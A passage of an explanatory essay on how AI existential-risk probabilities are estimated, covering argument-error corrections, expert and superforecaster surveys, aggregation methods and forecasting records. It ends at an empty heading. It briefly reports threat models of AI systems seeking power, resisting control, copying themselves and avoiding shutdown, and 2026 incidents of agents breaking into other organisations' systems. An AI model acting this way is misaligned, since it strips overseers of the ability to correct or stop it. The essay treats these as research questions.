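A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

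P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a million. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility of error, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

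A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Experts have also made large mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4–8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, producing fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

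Safety studies for particle colliders show the problem most clearly. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did turn out to have a flaw. The physicists had counted the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that people can only observe a history in which the Earth survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument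 does not necessarily mean that the collider is dangerous.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. The physics may imply a number that small, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify it as an overall probability. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, as the collider's safety report did, so that all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support.

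A 1 in 1,000 chance of error would hardly change Carlsmith's 5%, but the chance that something is wrong with a six-step argument about unbuilt technology is surely much higher. Suppose it is 30%. If the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed, the total falls to 3.8%, and if that risk is 20%, the total rises to 9.5%. The correction can go in either direction because 5% is not an extreme figure.

Extreme figures are far more sensitive to possible errors in the reasoning behind them. If Thorstad's reasoning had a 1% chance of being mistaken, and the risk in that case were Carlsmith's 5%, the total risk would be at least 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's estimate. Yampolskiy's 99.99% has the same weakness. If he had a 1% chance of being wrong, and humanity had an even chance of survival in that case, its overall chance of survival would be about 50 times the 0.01% he allows. If either man's number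 already includes such doubts, he has to defend being that certain after counting every way he might be wrong.

### Calculated risks and actual accidents

Engineers also combine the probabilities of separate failures, and some of their machines have run often enough to check the results. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman described this gap in his appendix to the official inquiry. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

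The estimates for nuclear reactors were better. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 years in total, and five cores had melted, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,700 years, or one melted reactor per 2,800, which is about four to seven times the calculated rate. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the study covered two American designs and Chernobyl had a very different one. At Fukushima a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors, so safeguards that might have seemed independent failed together.

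Famous accidents are a biased sample, since few people write about risk calculations that turned out to be right, so these two cases can't be used to estimate how often engineers underestimate risk. They do show how much the inputs matter. The reactor study used records of how often pumps, valves and other parts fail, and its estimate came within a factor of ten. Carlsmith had no such records for any of his premises.

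*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this difference is only one of degree. The engineers who warned NASA about Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a fair defence of acting on imperfect estimates. But the Challenger engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and knew which part might fail and how. Nobody has comparable evidence about how an AI system would permanently disempower humanity.

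### A formula without a theory

A good theory can make up for missing records. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes can state the exact odds of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Physics similarly makes it possible to estimate the risk from asteroids. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern AI, and no accepted theory covers either. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, knowing when AGI will arrive would not help determine whether people could control it.

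They also argue that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. This limits the formula in *Probing the Improbable*, because its users have to guess both the chance that the model is wrong and the risk if it is. The preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2026 reissue of their essay, warns policymakers that p(doom) figures, unlike almost every other numerical forecast they see, don't come from a validated model or method.

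*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains why the lack of a theory makes disagreements last. Two astronomers may start with very different assumptions about asteroid impacts, but their estimates will converge as they collect observations. Carlsmith and Thorstad have no agreed way to turn observations into a probability for premise 5, so each can study the same AI systems for years and keep his original figure.

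Even so, splitting the problem into parts can show people what they disagree about. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, though he is more confident that the systems in premise 1 will be feasible. Nearly all the gap comes from premise 3, where his figure is 400 times lower, and premise 5, where it is 80 times lower. The other four premises together account for a factor of about seven. Anyone who wants to settle the argument can ignore AI timelines and concentrate on why a system would seek power and whether it could keep it.

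Thorstad (2026) has since set out part of his case at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The paper examines the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Philosophers can examine that argument, and researchers can look for relevant evidence in how AI agents behave. The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into other organisations' systems, provide a little such evidence, though they caused far less than $1 trillion in damage.

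The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith for different reasons. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they were more worried than he was that people would build such systems and find them hard to make safe. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, because they expected failures to stay smaller and people to remain in control, and were much less sure that losing control would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that last question as largely philosophical rather than a matter of forecasting. Someone who saw only the totals, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, might think the superforecasters were just less worried about AI.

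Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they object only to basing public policy on forecasts of AI risk, not to making them as research. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that policymakers can use probabilities too, alongside scenario planning and forecasts in words. The separate premises may be more useful to policymakers than the overall probability calculated from them, since a government can ask which premise a proposed law would make less likely.

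This works only if people understand the premises the same way, and Carlsmith concedes that his wording isn't precise enough to guarantee that. One anonymous reviewer gave premise 6 a probability far below 0.1%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. The note beside the reviewer's figure suggests the reviewer may have misread the premise.

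## What do surveys and tournaments find when they ask?

Only a dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report, but much larger groups have answered simpler questions about the risk from AI. The most recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

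The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for conditional forecasts. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecasts for both scenarios.

| Experts' median for a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
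|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts thought the risk by 2050 or 2100 was about five times higher after rapid progress than after slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill one person in ten, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. Futures in which AI advances slowly may also differ in other ways, as may futures in which governments sign a treaty, so the comparison doesn't show that slowing AI down would make the world five times safer.

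Experts thought a smaller AI disaster was far more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A journalist could truthfully report either the 62% or the experts' 2% for the larger disaster as their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2050.

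When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its LEAP panel in 2025, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. In the first three rounds, which were mostly about AI progress, the four professions gave very similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their professions did little to predict their answers.

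### Why another study's figures are so much higher

A second group of experts gave much higher probabilities for the period to 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method: the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

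This is more than 30 times the LEAP experts' 0.3%, but the two groups may not disagree much, because the Delphi study set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". It counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. The LEAP question required about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is also less remote than it sounds, since Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and at that rate the total would pass $100 billion in five years.

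Saeri and colleagues told the experts to assume that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, so the answers are warnings about what could happen without them. When the experts assumed that people would adopt practical safeguards, only five of the 24 risks stayed at 10% or more, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The 24 probabilities can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that slightly different thresholds could move some risks across the 10% line.

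### What AI researchers said in 2023

The most widely quoted figure, 5%, comes from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the survey team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

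Each researcher received a random selection of the questions. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers spanning 19 percentage points, so the 5% median alone is a poor summary of their views.

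In a similar survey in 2022, the median answer to this question was also 5%, and the mean was 15.7%. Researchers in that survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the later survey, that date moved forward to 2047, but estimates of the risk hardly changed. Perhaps researchers thought the danger didn't depend on when such machines arrived. Or perhaps many people write "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and would write it regardless of progress in AI. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, and the second would make the 5% much less informative.

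### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better answers than a one-time survey gives by making people defend their answers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. They made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The Institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

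Nobody can collect a prize in 2100, so for distant questions the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and their rewards depended on how close they came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians for superforecasters and AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
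| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it was 200 times as high, although both figures were tiny. The experts' 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 is also more than twice the 5% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 for almost the same event. The tournament's 12% came from 30 AI specialists, while LEAP's experts also include economists and people who work on policy, so the difference doesn't show that experts became less worried.

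In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement must have been about what AGI would do rather than whether it would arrive.

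Disagreement within each group was larger still. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly 0% on each of four questions about extinction. The AI experts' estimates were closer together, but even excluding two much lower answers, they ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

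Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if they had looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, which is easier when no one will live to see the forecasts proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

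In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants gave more ordinary reasons for the continued disagreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for a reply in a written thread and forgetting his own reasoning by then. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter also noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If these were the main problems, a better format might reduce the disagreement. The Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives their estimates as 20% for the worried side and 0.12% for the sceptics.

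The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths of predictors, among both superforecasters and experts, on the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best predictors estimated 0.4% and the worst 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

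At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. If everyone assumes that other people think roughly as they do, somebody who puts the risk at 1% will predict the others fairly well, because many of them also gave low figures, while somebody who puts it at 50% will predict them badly, whether or not either understands the others' arguments. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

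Despite their different estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defends publishing the numbers even though both groups might be wrong. People who debate AI policy often assume that the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. With published figures, they can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the tournament's participants and explain why.

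### The same question in different words

Nobody can yet check which of these long-range answers are right, but researchers have found that people often give different answers when the same question is asked in a different way.

The largest effect appeared when the Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for human extinction by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails in a coin toss and a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

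Percentages may lead people to give high answers. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write "1%" or "2%", which looks small on that scale. Written as 1 in 50, the same 2% looks enormous next to the risk of being struck by lightning. But the examples may equally have led people to give low answers, because several described very rare events. The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. One reader proposed separating the two effects by giving some people rare examples in percentages and others common examples in odds.

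It is also unclear how far the effect extends to specialists. A member of the Institute's staff, speaking for himself, said the size of the drop had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the experts' figures could fall by a factor of 10,000 and the effect would still be smaller. Such a fall would turn the AI experts' 3% in the tournament into about 1 in 300,000. The staff member said that there was little research on low-probability forecasts and that the Institute had started a project on them.

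Question wording also affects professional AI researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked a second random group for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could do this, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the second group's median was 10%, compared with 5% for the group asked about AI advances in general, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The same pattern had appeared in 2022. Describing a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

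Another version of the question produced a lower mean. Researchers assumed that machines able to do every task better than humans would exist, and divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to the worst outcome, with human extinction as the example. That assumption should make extinction by AI more likely, if it has any effect, so having to assign probabilities to good outcomes as well apparently lowered the answers.

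Wording also changed the same researchers' forecasts of progress. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. They gave machines the same chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to a question may not be an accurate guide, but they still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

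Mistakes can also occur in reporting the answers. LEAP's first report stated that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose that scenario will answer 30% however confident she is in that prediction, so her answer is not a probability. Readers noticed the mistake, and the Institute corrected the report in November 2025.

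### Who answers, and what they have read

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the talk, the audience answered almost the same question as the AI researchers in 2023, whose median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median among the 89 people who answered both times rose from about 50% to about 70%.

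These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, which probably explains much of the difference. The wording also contributed, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers are closer to warnings than to all-things-considered forecasts. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% had to give the same answer as someone who believed it was 4%.

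The ranges also make the effect of the talk look larger than it was. The median rose by 20 points because it moved from one range to the next, but the mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Among people who had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

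An hour of talk and discussion moved a third of this audience upward, but hardly anyone in the tournament moved during four months of argument. The audience included newcomers and heard from one committed speaker, though the moderator, Kestin, put counterarguments to him. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree, even though the poll was anonymous. A survey of people who have only just heard the case for doom may partly measure how persuasive the speaker was.

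Selection affects expert studies too. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who agree to spend months debating human extinction are probably not typical of their profession. Grace and colleagues reached a much broader group, but 85% of the people they contacted didn't reply. The researchers looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found no large effect.

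Familiarity with the arguments is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either selection or knowledge. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it only a little. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in more detail and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis about power-seeking that Thorstad examined, or knew only its name. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

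Field found that experts' opinions formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Because people in different clusters start with different ideas of what AI will be, they can give very different probabilities without disagreeing about any experiment.

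Field infers that explaining the basic concepts better would help. That would follow if unfamiliarity made people complacent, but people who find the subject silly also have little reason to read about it, and people who find it alarming may take jobs in AI safety. His sample can't show which explanation is right. Only 10% of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The people most concerned about AI were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that unfamiliarity with it makes people worry.

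### Which average?

Even after choosing the question and the people, a researcher has to turn many answers into one number. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5%. The mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 5% + 20% + 90%) / 5 = 23.2%.

Bates used a third method, the geometric mean of odds, for his simulation. It converts each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen. A 20% risk becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a 90% risk becomes 9. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.065. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.065/1.065, or about 6%. So the same five answers can give a headline figure of 5%, 6% or 23%, depending on the method.

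The median best describes what a typical member of the group believes. A joke or typing error at either end hardly affects it, but serious changes of opinion there can also leave it unchanged. If the two most worried people both became certain of doom, the median would still be 5%.

The mean suits someone who must make a decision and thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. That is why Bates's readers preferred it for betting. One person's answer accounts for 18 of the mean's 23 points here, so anyone who uses the mean should ask whether that person deserves as much weight as the others. In the 2023 survey, high answers like this one raised the mean to 16.2%, while the median was 5%.

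The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the five people have looked at different evidence and are each about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which isn't generally true of the mean. But the geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. If the most sceptical person says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result drops from 6% to 1.6%, while the mean hardly changes. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other four people say. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* avoids this by leaving out the zeros, but that also removes some of the most sceptical forecasters and raises the result.

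All three methods work better when people make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out. People who have read the same few books or come from the same small community may all be wrong in the same direction. Adding more of them to the survey would make the average more stable without bringing it closer to the truth.

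## Does a good forecasting record carry over to doom?

A researcher could give more weight to people who have forecast well in the past, instead of counting everyone's answer equally. Superforecasters have the best records, and their low estimates of the risk from AI give sceptics one of their better arguments. That argument holds only if skill on questions that resolve within about a year carries over to a question about the end of humanity.

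### What a score can show

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a government will fall this year and a 20% chance that a central bank will raise interest rates. The government falls, and the bank leaves rates alone. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, she gets

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04,

an average of 0.025. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Two good answers could be luck, but over a few hundred questions luck mostly evens out.

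We could score a forecast of extinction only if people survived, and survival would be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one person gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, another gave 10%, and people are still here in 2100. The first had given survival a 99% chance and the second 90%, so survival favours the first by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1. If we initially thought each was equally likely to have the right figure, we should now give the first a 52% chance. It would take 32 separate trials like this, all ending in survival, to favour the first by 20 to 1.

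The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about small probabilities, even for events that can be scored. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.1% does worse than one who says 1% by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008 per question, which is too little to affect anyone's ranking in an ordinary tournament. Someone could therefore become a superforecaster without being able to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000, and much of the disagreement about AI concerns figures of that size.

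The long time span is another obstacle. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) notes that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast for 2100 made in 2022 covers a period more than 130 times as long. The paper cites one study of 25-year forecasts, in which experts beat simple base rates on at least some kinds of question but were much less accurate than on two-year forecasts.

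### How the 2022 tournament turned out

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament answered both short-range questions and questions about extinction, so the Institute could check whether the most accurate forecasters agreed about the distant risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

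| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

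Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen, so their better AI forecasts may reflect enthusiasm for their own subject as well as knowledge of it.

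The four AI questions all depend on how fast AI improves, so they aren't independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 (24.6% against 9.7%). The right figure is probably somewhere between the two, but it isn't direct evidence about danger. When both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. A superforecaster could therefore accept that the experts were right about progress and still be far less worried.

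Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. These algorithms don't help estimate the probability of doom. A forecaster who assumes that nothing will change gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and would have an excellent score for every year before an extinction.

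The participants had some skill, since educated members of the public scored, on average, only about as well as a participant near the bottom 3% of the tournament. But accuracy on the short-range questions barely correlated with views on long-range risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Neither side can therefore claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with it.

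Skill may still help with distant questions. With only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score. If luck accounts for half the variation between people, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2, which would be easy to miss in a study of this size. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

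### The search for a question that would settle it

The Institute also tried to find out what evidence would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to understand why. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

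They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined that term more narrowly than most people who quote a p(doom). Humanity had to die out, or collapse for at least a million years to fewer than a million people or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would not count.

At the end of the project, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, about a 170-fold difference. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for policymakers, instead quotes the medians from the start of the project, 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference.

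Even that small movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. They had become more hopeful about the response, but not necessarily about the technology. Another of the six had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, so the lower estimate didn't mean that this participant expected a good future.

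Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments, mostly in the other side's own terms. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that when the sceptics listed the best arguments for concern, they left out the worried group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Nate Soares raised the same point as an objection to Carlsmith's method.

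Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They then forecast the answers to 33 of the most promising, most of which would resolve by 2030. The best question for narrowing the gap between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, one from each side, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

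Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't believe there is more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also illustrate what a fairly informative question would look like for a worried person at 25%. She thinks a yes has a 20% chance and would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%:

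0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The more likely answer changes the forecaster's estimate by less than five points. The 5% reduction is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could close much more of the gap. The Institute also didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is roughly that kind of evidence, although an AI would have to do more than break into a company's systems to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics who are no more worried than they were in 2023 should be able to explain why the break-in doesn't count as evidence.

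The sceptical and worried groups already agreed on some questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They disagreed about timing, with the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450.

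Rosenberg and colleagues connect this to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that other species have often died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. One reader of the online summary thought that worried people had to rely on theory because they were predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. The second reader assumed that the sceptics' records are evidence of good judgement on this question, and the tournament provides little support for that.

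### AI models as forecasters

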